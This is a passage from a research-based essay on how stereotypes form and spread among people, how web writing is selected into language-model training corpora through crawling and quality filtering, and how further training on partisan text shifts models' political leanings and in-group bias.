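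Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014) found in *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution* that retelling can even create stereotypes where none existed. They drew 27 cartoon aliens that differed in colour, shape and movement, and randomly gave each one six personality traits from a list of 48. They arranged 168 students in 24 chains of seven. The first student in each chain studied 13 of the aliens, then picked six traits for each of the 27, including the 14 she had never seen. Her answers, right or wrong, became the study material for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

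The first students used 39 different traits on average, and the seventh used 22. Aliens that looked alike had come to share traits. At the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful, while green ones were vulgar. Students' answers matched those of the person before them 15 percent of the time at the start of the chain and 46 percent at the end, because these stereotypes made the task easier. The final answers matched the original descriptions 13 percent of the time, about as often as guesses would.

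No student had a motive to disparage an alien, and the original descriptions contained no group differences to exaggerate. Where groups do differ, Martin and colleagues expect retelling to amplify the difference, citing research by Lyons and Kashima (2003). A stereotype formed through retelling passes from one person to the next, unlike the favourites in the game about Tufas and Wekis, so retelling can help explain why many people hold the same false belief.

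The experiment probably overstates how fast this happens. The students had to guess about aliens they had not seen, and the next student received the guesses as fact. In ordinary conversation people can admit that they don't know, and listeners can sometimes check. Online, a repost also copies the original exactly, even after thousands of accounts have shared it. But bloggers and commenters often paraphrase, summarise or recall something they read last month, and that kind of retelling does change a story.

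This can happen without software that personalises what people see. An echo chamber might strengthen the effect, because the people being described are not there to object. Martin and colleagues did not test this, because the aliens in their study were fictional and could not object.

### Pictures that show the wrong proportions

People can get a distorted picture even from varied material. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, studied gender associations for 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "nurse" and roles such as "neighbour". They collected the top 100 Google images for each category and added images from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, for a total of more than one million. Paid workers classified the faces as male or female. For text, the researchers used word embeddings to measure how closely each category was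 associated with words for women and men in a large collection of news.

Both measures ran from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Gender associations were stronger in images than in text, for both female and male categories. Images also overrepresented men. Across the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to official American employment figures, the average score was 0.08 in those figures and 0.15 in Google Images, equivalent to male shares of 54 and 57.5 percent. The average for news text was zero.

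One reason for the difference is that a photograph of a doctor usually reveals the doctor's gender, while a sentence about a doctor may not mention it. The comparison of strength between images and text is less certain than the comparison with employment figures, because the researchers counted faces in images but measured distances between words in text, and had to rescale the text scores to compare the two. They report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result.

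Each search came from a new Google account with no history, so personalisation cannot explain the skew. Everyone who searched from such an account would have seen roughly the same unrepresentative pictures. This is almost the opposite of a filter bubble, and it may matter more for shared stereotypes because it pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction. A later analysis of 1.4 million online images, described in Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, suggests that online images also show women as younger than men.

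Personalisation could add to the skew. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Guilbeault says that image search adapts to users, so someone who clicks on female nurses is more likely to see female nurses next time. That would be a feedback loop, but researchers cannot test for it with searches from new accounts.

To test whether the pictures change beliefs, Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 450 Americans, 423 of whom completed the task. Participants in one group searched for images of 22 occupations, those in another searched Google News for descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants used a slider to indicate which gender they associated with an occupation.

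The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The text and control groups hardly differed. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the image group rated it at −0.62.

Participants gave each rating just after uploading a picture, so some may have been describing the picture. A delayed test would help settle this, but the researchers retested only implicit bias, measured by how quickly people paired women with the arts and men with science. Three days later, the image group still showed more of this bias than the control group. However, the image group had not differed significantly from the text group even on the first day, and the researchers call the implicit results suggestive. The experiment is good evidence that pictures shift what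 people say about an occupation within minutes, but weak evidence that the change lasts.

*Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites a similar effect in an experiment by Kay (2015), where search results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 percent.

### From search results to hiring

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, studied how people use such impressions. They began by searching Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, and later repeated the search for 52 countries. Both times, the results contained a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality, with a correlation of about 0.5.

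They then showed 130 Americans image results for four jobs that few people know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. The pictures for some jobs were 90 percent men, like the results for "person" in Hungary or Turkey, while those for the others were half women, as in Iceland or Finland. Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume that a member of each profession was a man. Afterwards, they picked a woman as the more likely member 58 percent of the time for jobs with balanced pictures and 31 percent of the time for jobs with mostly male ones. Balanced pictures also made participants about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman when they had to hire either a man or a woman.

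Most of that gap came from the balanced pictures, which reversed the initial assumption. The male-dominated pictures left that assumption roughly unchanged, although they strengthened it in a second experiment. A skewed display may therefore do more to preserve an existing stereotype than to strengthen it.

The effects were also much larger than those Guilbeault and colleagues found, probably because the participants had never met a peruker, whereas a person who has known dozens of nurses has other evidence to weigh against a page of pictures. This suggests that skewed displays most influence beliefs about people the viewer rarely meets, so limited contact with a group and skewed pictures of it could reinforce each other.

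### Exaggerated pictures of political opponents

Political opponents are a good test of this idea, because many people know them mainly through the media. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans about the make-up of the two main parties. On average, respondents thought 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 percent were. They thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did.

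People made larger errors about the other party than about their own, as one would expect if limited contact were partly to blame. But they also exaggerated the make-up of their own party, even though Democrats, for example, meet plenty of Democrats. The model by Bordalo and colleagues fits this error better than limited contact does, since a type of person can distinguish one group from another and still be rare in both. Someone with a varied feed could therefore still picture Republicans as rich.

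When Ahler and Sood gave participants the true figures, the participants came to see the other party's supporters as less extreme. A statistic about a group can apparently correct some errors without anyone meeting its members.

### Does wider exposure weaken stereotypes?

Widening people's exposure may not undo the effects of narrow exposure. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid regular Twitter users who were Democrats or Republicans to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

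The study shows that reading opposing views can push people further from them, as Nguyen's account of echo chambers would predict for people who already distrust the other side. But it measured opinions on policy, so it does not show that anyone's stereotypes grew stronger. The participants also read posts by leaders and commentators, who may not represent ordinary voters well.

Much more research concerns meetings between ordinary people. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from the authorities. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reviewed the 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. Like earlier reviews, it found that contact typically reduces prejudice. The average effect was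 0.39 standard deviations, but it was close to zero in the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, therefore considered only experiments that researchers had registered beforehand, and only the outcomes they had named as primary. He found 41 such experiments, with 39,623 participants. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people with a favourable attitude from 50 to 54 percent. When contact was part of a larger programme, such as job training, the effect was 0.13. Face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programmes would make relations slightly worse.

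In one experiment, contact with another group changed how people treated the individuals they met more than how they regarded the whole group. Iraqi Christians played football in teams that were either all Christian or mixed with Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, players from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than those from all-Christian teams to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul or go to a mixed social event. People may keep a stereotype about a group by treating the members they like as exceptions.

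Few of these experiments measured stereotypes directly, and those that did had mixed results. Norwegian soldiers who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but not of immigrants' overall effect on the country. In Hungarian schools, researchers seated some pupils beside a classmate of the other sex for hundreds of hours, but this had no detectable effect on what pupils believed about the other sex's ability.

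These results fit poorly with the theory that stereotypes persist because people stop meeting one another. If that were the main cause, keeping people together for weeks should correct many of their errors. But a person who grew up with a stereotype may need more evidence to abandon it than someone who formed a bad impression last week, and the theory gives little basis for estimating how much more.

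The seven online experiments in Lowe's review had more encouraging results, with effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than those of face-to-face contact. Six of them paired political opponents, usually in a text chat. In one, Americans discussed the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party, and three days later their animosity towards that party was 0.36 standard deviations lower than among people who had written an essay on the same topic. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Still, the contrast with Bail's experiment suggests that it matters whom people meet online and whether they can talk to them. Adding more posts by opposing politicians to a feed would resemble Bail's experiment more than the chats.

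## Whose writing ends up in the training data?

Someone may come to believe, from rude posts or second-hand stories, that immigrants are lazy. A language model can learn this belief from her only if she writes it on a web page, a crawler can open the page, and a quality filter keeps it. Each step favours some people's writing over other people's. The first step excludes most people, because they post almost nothing.

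### A few people write most of the posts

In South Korea, 10 percent of Twitter users post 80 percent of the content and more than half contribute almost nothing, according to *Census of Twitter users*. Posting was even more concentrated in the four forums studied in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, where the most active 1 percent of members wrote about 74 percent of the posts and the least active 90 percent wrote less than 2 percent.

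This imbalance distorts a corpus only if the busiest writers hold different beliefs from everyone else. For some kinds of writing, their beliefs may be roughly the same. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2016) found that the quality of people's film reviews on Amazon had little to do with how many they wrote.

The people who write the most about politics online are not typical. The psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror in a 2024 paper because, in TechSpot's summary, it amplifies extreme voices and mutes moderate ones. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that the top 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content. It also describes an analysis that traced discussion on X of mass deportations from Britain to a handful of fringe far-right accounts.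 Van Bavel said in a PBS interview, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality* (Yang, Young and Vela), that people with extreme beliefs post by far the most.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 users hold a hostile stereotype and write nine posts each, while the other 90 write one each. These 10 users then write 90 of the 180 posts, or half. If a quality filter removes half of their posts and keeps everyone else's, they still account for 45 of the remaining 135 posts, or one third. The filter would have to remove 80 of their 90 posts to reduce their share to 10 percent, the same as their share of users.

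But hostile people also write about other things. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) used a Google program to score the toxicity of Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021. Only 3.1 percent of accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, but they wrote a third of all comments, making them about 16 times as active as the others. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since people who comment more often have more chances to post something severely toxic.

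Toxic comments made up 0.8 percent of all comments and about one in 40 of the comments from these accounts. If the hostile users in the example behaved the same way, they would still supply a third of the filtered corpus, but less than 1 percent of it would be openly hostile. Roughly one Reddit comment in 900 attacked people's identity. Kumar and colleagues set a strict threshold, so they missed some abuse. A toxicity score is also a poor measure of polite stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman.

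### What a crawler can reach

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl estimates that its archive supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Some of the largest AI companies also run their own crawlers.

The crawler cannot visit everything, so it ranks websites. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how it does this. Since 2017 the ranking has relied on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all others in the network of links. A program finds the shortest chain of links from every other site, divides one by the length of each chain, and adds up the results. A newspaper that 100 sites link to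 directly, and that 1,000 more reach in two links, scores 100 + 1,000/2 = 600 from those sites. A village history society that four sites link to directly, and that 40 more reach in two links, scores 24. The crawler is more likely to visit the newspaper, and takes more of its pages.

Common Crawl thus collects more from sites that other sites link to, whatever those sites contain. Its staff also told Baack that the archive is far from a complete copy of the web. In August 2023 they had a list of 25 billion page addresses, but they stop each crawl at about 3 billion. Around half of the addresses in a monthly crawl were also in an earlier one. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and many multilingual sites send it their English version.

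Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, and Facebook has blocked it for years. This leaves a gap in the five-claim argument, because much of the best evidence on narrow exposure comes from Facebook, and posts in private Facebook groups cannot reach a model through Common Crawl. They could reach a model trained by Meta, which does not need a crawler to read its own platform. For other developers, the relevant writing is on open forums, blogs, comment pages and news sites, where researchers have studied personalisation much less.

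### From Reddit links to quality filters

OpenAI relied on the judgement of Reddit users to find good pages for training GPT-2, its 2019 model. Reddit users vote posts up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected the pages linked in Reddit posts up to December 2017 that had at least three karma, and called the result WebText.

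Reddit users chose the pages in such corpora but mostly did not write them, although people sometimes describe the corpora as Reddit text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open copy of WebText and found that mainstream news dominated it. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supplied the most documents, and 1 percent of the web domains supplied 75 percent of the total. Reddit's users were also an unusual group. In 2016, 71 percent were men, 59 percent were under 30, and 43 percent called themselves liberal, against 19 percent conservative. Baack objects that Reddit also has toxic communities, whose votes count like anyone else's, so the corpora probably include some of their favourite pages.

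WebText was too small for GPT-3, so OpenAI used it as an example of good text to train a classifier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company's paper on GPT-3, describes how the classifier was trained to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. OpenAI kept mostly the pages that scored highly, along with some lower-scoring ones.

Bender and colleagues had complained that nobody knew what this filter removed. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and tested it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar subjects everywhere and researchers can match their addresses to census data.

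Papers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, where homes were worth twice as much, or where the school had four times as many pupils. But these advantages tend to go together. The results imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees, and a school with a quarter as many pupils in a wholly rural county, in an area where 20 percent have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. These characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural papers did well.

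Subject and style made more difference than geography. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Other things being equal, a short forum post in the first person would therefore score lower, whoever wrote it.

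Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. A filter like this would probably penalise a crude insult about a group on a message board, but it might well pass the same claim written in the style of a newspaper column.

A quality filter may not even reduce the share of hostile text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested one that had also learned from an open copy of WebText. It removed 45 percent of all sentences, but only about 31 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. If the filter in the example of 100 users worked at these rates, the hostile users' share would rise from 50 percent to about 56 percent instead of falling to a third. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that toxicity classifiers often show racial and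 linguistic bias, so the flags are themselves unreliable. Still, the example's assumption that a quality filter removes half of the hostile posts and nothing else seems too optimistic.

### Newer filters reward different styles

Developers have since changed their idea of good text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter that used random web pages as bad examples. Reddit users themselves wrote half of the good examples, which paired questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum for simple explanations, with their highest-scoring answers. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic text in which an assistant follows instructions.

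The filter learned to favour explanations and answers over encyclopaedic prose, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the filter gave some well-written, informative texts a zero probability of being good, and suggests that it had learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality. A BBC report used as an example of good writing in 2020 could therefore have failed a leading filter in 2024.

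Another common type of filter selects pages for their educational value. A large language model rates a sample of pages, and a smaller program learns to imitate its ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such filters by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the filter, about 5 to 7 percent of the pages that had scored too low to enter a corpus now scored high enough. The filters also gave some subjects, such as science, much higher scores than others.

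These filters can still help produce a capable model, which is their purpose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that they help by removing the worst text, even though the remaining text does not closely resemble the good examples. In one case, the classifier had simply learned to prefer short documents.

All these filters respond largely to how a text is written. A confident, impersonal paragraph that stereotypes women would probably score better than an angry one, and readers may also find it more believable. The choice of filter can also change whose assumptions end up in a corpus, since journalists, Wikipedia editors and people who explain things on Reddit are different groups. None of these studies measured whether the resulting corpora contained more or fewer stereotypes.

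### Who blocks the crawlers and who sells

Site owners can keep their writing out of training data with a file called robots.txt, which lists what named crawlers should not collect. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

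In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most visited sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's. News organisations blocked it more often than most. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, they found that 58 percent of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Among outlets with a strong record of factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked it, compared with 3.7 percent of those with a poor record.

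If nothing else changed, a new crawl would contain less careful journalism and more partisan material than an old one. In FineWeb, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between the 2020 and 2025 releases, while the share from sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call hyperpartisan rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. They do not claim that the blocks caused these changes.

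The second pair of figures is less worrying than it sounds, because the study counted a site as hyperpartisan if the registered voters who shared its links on Twitter came mostly from one party, whatever the site published. Many of these sites probably belong to universities and churches. In text from the left-leaning group, "student" appeared unusually often with "Yale", and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. In text from the right-leaning group, "Jesus" appeared unusually often with "God".

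Right-leaning and left-leaning sites wrote differently about minorities. Compared with sites that had balanced audiences, right-leaning sites unusually often used "immigrant" in the same sentence as "illegal" and "transgender" in the same sentence as "children", while left-leaning sites unusually often paired "immigrant" with "detention" and "transgender" with "rights". Changing the mix of sites would therefore change the word associations in a model's training data, though a frequent word pair can come from writers endorsing a stereotype or from writers reporting on one.

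The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde and several other newspapers block most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's because they have licensing agreements with the company. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, report an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times. Reddit also has a deal with OpenAI. Bloggers and small newspapers can hardly negotiate with every AI company, so they can only block the crawlers or let them in without payment. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to respect such refusals.

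The effect of the blocks therefore depends on who is training the model. A company with money can license much of the journalism that publishers have blocked, but a university or small company that relies on Common Crawl cannot. A larger share of its corpus will come from sites that don't block crawlers.

### The politics of finished corpora

Researchers can directly sample the corpus that remains after these steps if the developer has published it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random documents from four pretraining corpora and examined two post-training datasets. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both centrist documents and those with no political content.

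| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

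On average, 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side. There were about two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the pretraining corpora, and about three across all six datasets, because the ratio was higher in the two post-training datasets. The true imbalance may be larger, because in tests the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also sorted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet instead of by the models' labels, and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in the three corpora they could check.

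Left-leaning documents often concerned racial minorities, gender equality, housing or renewable energy. Right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, Christianity, gun laws and abortion.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hostile forums dominate training data. About 19 in 20 documents take no political side, and the rest lean towards the side that writes more about minority rights. Gururangan and colleagues' experiment is further evidence against the idea, since the GPT-3 filter scored professional news higher than amateur writing. Anyone who thinks models learn prejudice mainly from far-right message boards would have to explain how so little material could outweigh the rest.

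But neither study tested for stereotypes. A left-leaning article can stereotype rural voters or the police, and an apolitical one can stereotype women. Wedding announcements, match reports and advertisements for kitchen cleaner carry assumptions about the sexes, yet the audit would have labelled most of them politically neutral. A corpus of respectable mainstream writing will contain widely accepted stereotypes, which the filters were not designed to remove.

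A small percentage can also be a lot of text. Attacks on people's identity make up about 0.1 percent of Reddit comments. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 10 billion tokens of such attacks, as much text as 100,000 novels. A model trained on it would have plenty of examples to learn from, even though the rest of the corpus would be about a thousand times larger.

### A corpus pools every bubble

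A deeper problem with blaming filter bubbles for what models learn is that a crawler copies what people wrote and has no record of who read it. Suppose that 1,000 people each write ten posts about immigrants, and that half of the people are hostile. If their feeds show everyone a mixture, the crawler collects 5,000 hostile posts and 5,000 friendly ones. If the feeds instead sort people into two bubbles, so that hostile users see only hostile posts and friendly users only friendly ones, the crawler still collects 5,000 of each.

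Sorting readers into bubbles changes the corpus only if it changes what people write or how often they write. Suppose a population consists of 500 hostile people and 500 others, who each write ten posts. If the hostile people encouraged one another and wrote 15 posts each instead, they would supply 7,500 of 12,500 posts, or 60 percent. If both groups increased their output by the same percentage, each would still supply half.

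Stereotypes about political opponents do not cancel out as opposing views on taxation might. When Democrats and Republicans write more insults about each other, the corpus keeps its political balance but contains more stereotypes of both parties. A study that measured only the corpus's political leaning would not detect the change.

Some evidence suggests that exposure affects what people write. In the interview with Yang and colleagues, Van Bavel described an experiment in which he and others paid people a few dollars to unfollow some of the most partisan accounts on X. Afterwards, the participants felt less animosity towards the other party and shared more accurate information, and the effects lasted up to 11 months. This is the most direct support for a link between what people see and what they write, because the experiment changed what participants saw, and what they shared then changed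 too. But sharing somebody else's article is different from writing about a group, and the participants had chosen to follow these extreme accounts.

People also adapt to where they are writing. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research that found that almost anyone can behave like a troll in the wrong mood and setting, and that Reddit communities develop their own norms about what members may say. In their own data, occasional offenders wrote 71 percent of the toxic comments. If most hostile posts come from people who are usually civil, their surroundings could plausibly influence what they write.

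Ranking may also affect how often people write, since the algorithmic feeds in the Meta and X experiments increased use of the platforms. More use probably means more posts, but if everyone's posting rose by the same percentage, each person's share of the text would not change.

*The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) offers a theory of how a distorted view of others could change behaviour. Popular people appear in many social circles, so people see more of them than their numbers warrant. If popular people also do more of something, such as drinking, others overestimate how common it is and then do more of it themselves. Hostile posting could spread in the same way if prolific posters made it look normal.

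The other mechanism is that people stop posting. In a simulation, *Modelling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* (2023) found that a motivated minority can silence a majority that disagrees with it. The effect arose because some users on social networks have far more connections than others, and it occurred whatever the size of the minority. In the example of 100 users, if half of the 90 ordinary users stop posting, the hostile users write 90 of the 135 posts, or two thirds. After a filter removes half of the hostile posts, the rest still make up half of the corpus, the same share as before the ordinary users fell silent and the filter was applied.

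Both are models of simplified people, and silence is difficult to study in real data because people who say nothing leave no posts to count. Filter bubbles also don't explain this silence well. People fall silent because they see hostile posts and take them for the general opinion. A perfect bubble would hide those posts, and they would keep writing. On Reddit, 55 percent of accounts commented directly in a thread that contained a toxic comment, so many people there are not shielded from hostile posts. If hostile writers make up more of a corpus because others stop writing, the cause is exposure to hostile posts rather than isolation from them.

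## Do models take on the outlook of the communities they are trained on?

A web corpus mixes the writing of people who never read one another. A model trained on it could end up with an average of their views, but next-word prediction also trains the model to tell communities apart, because its predictions improve when they reflect who seems to be writing.

### How word patterns become associations with groups

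Suppose that half of the posts about immigrants in a corpus come from hostile writers, who follow the words "immigrants are" with an insult 90 percent of the time. The other half come from friendly writers, who do so 10 percent of the time. A model that ignored everything before those two words would do best by giving an insult a probability of 50 percent, for an average penalty of 0.69, calculated as in the nurse example. If the model can tell from the earlier sentences which kind of writer wrote the post, it can give an insult 90 percent for hostile writers and 10 percent for friendly ones, which lowers the average penalty to 0.33. Training therefore strengthens whatever parameters respond to clues about the writer, such as a slogan or a preferred word for people who crossed the border illegally.

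A model can also connect a group with a trait that never appeared beside it. As with word embeddings, training gives similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar surroundings. This helps the model write sensibly about rare words, but it also spreads stereotypes to them. For example, if "phlebotomist" (someone who draws blood) appears near many of the same words as "nurse", the model will tend to write about phlebotomists as women even if its corpus rarely mentions their sex.

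In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found that a large language model's internal calculations distinguish between communities. At one stage, a single weighted sum of the model's internal numbers separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, the sum ranks them correctly 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam strengthened or removed the corresponding component of those numbers while the model was writing, the output changed in tone and sometimes in stance.

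A model whose answers change with a question's wording has no single outlook to measure. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only the contested terms in political questions. This reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed models. A questionnaire with fixed wording therefore captures a model's default answers but misses much of what it has learned from partisan writers.

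To establish which text gave a model these associations, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same, because they cannot tell from studying a finished model.

### Further training on partisan text

Most universities can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so researchers usually continue pretraining a finished model on a small corpus of their choice. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. They assembled six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, because they wanted to measure the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

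The researchers then tested whether the models agreed with 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal), but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64, perhaps because people on Reddit argue more about social issues than journalists do.

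Feng and colleagues also split the corpora into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text were mostly further from the centre, so they seem to have absorbed the growing polarisation of political writing. But training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push its scores near the ends of the scale.

The quiz is a crude measure because its statements are vague and its scoring method is unclear. In a second test, which bears more directly on stereotypes, Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. On abuse of Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On abuse of white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored slightly higher, at 86.9 against 86.2. These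 differences are small, and the pattern was uneven, since the right-leaning Reddit version was also the worst of the four at recognising abuse of men. Still, the partisan text affected how well the models detected abuse of different groups, even though it had already been filtered for hate speech.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. One copy received further training on political text from Wikipedia, and another on matched text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In political debates, the Wikipedia copy adopted the views of left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-leaning users. The gap for the Grokipedia copy was close to zero, at −1.2 points.

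The original Qwen model leaned towards left-wing users, as the Wikipedia copy did. This would fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that published pretraining corpora contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, although nobody outside the company can check Qwen's own corpus.

### "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, measured whether models favour an in-group and disparage an out-group. This is closer to the hostility of an echo chamber than a political leaning is, since a model can lean left or right without disparaging anyone. They had each of 77 models write 2,000 sentences, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are", and used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative. They counted more frequent positive labels for the "We are" sentences as favour towards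 the in-group, and more frequent negative labels for the "They are" sentences as hostility towards the out-group.

Hu and colleagues found that, of the 56 models that could simply continue a sentence from "We are" or "They are", 52 favoured the in-group and 50 were hostile to the out-group. Across these models' sentences, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". They also found this pattern in human sentences from four pretraining corpora, where the figures were 68 and 70 percent. Most individual models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

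To test whether training text causes models to describe "we" more favorably than "they", the researchers trained several small models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 83 percent higher after "They are". The training raised these figures to 361 and 550 percent. Differences in odds look larger than the differences a reader would notice. If 20 percent of "We are" sentences were negative, 83 percent higher odds would make 31 percent of "They are" sentences negative, and 550 percent higher odds would make 62 percent negative.

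Extra training on partisan tweets visibly changed how one model continued the prompt "They are". Before that training, it wrote about being able to act as an agent of change. After training on Republican tweets, it wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and after training on Democratic tweets, it called the unnamed group "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

This comparison is weakened by the fact that the tweets differed from the models' earlier training text in more than partisanship. Twitter may be hostile whatever the subject, and Hu and colleagues did not train a version on non-political tweets. Their next experiment addresses much of this problem. They trained GPT-2 on the partisan tweets seven times, once with all the sentences and six times with different ones removed. When they removed every positive sentence about "us" and every negative sentence about "them",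 both biases fell to about the level of the original model or lower, although the model was still learning from partisan tweets. Those sentences were therefore responsible for most of the increase.

Removing only half of the positive or negative sentences made little difference, perhaps because it left much of the imbalance in place. If 80 of every 100 sentences about "them" are negative, deleting half of those leaves 40 negative sentences out of 60, or 67 percent. A filter that misses many hostile sentences may therefore do little to change what a model learns about outsiders.

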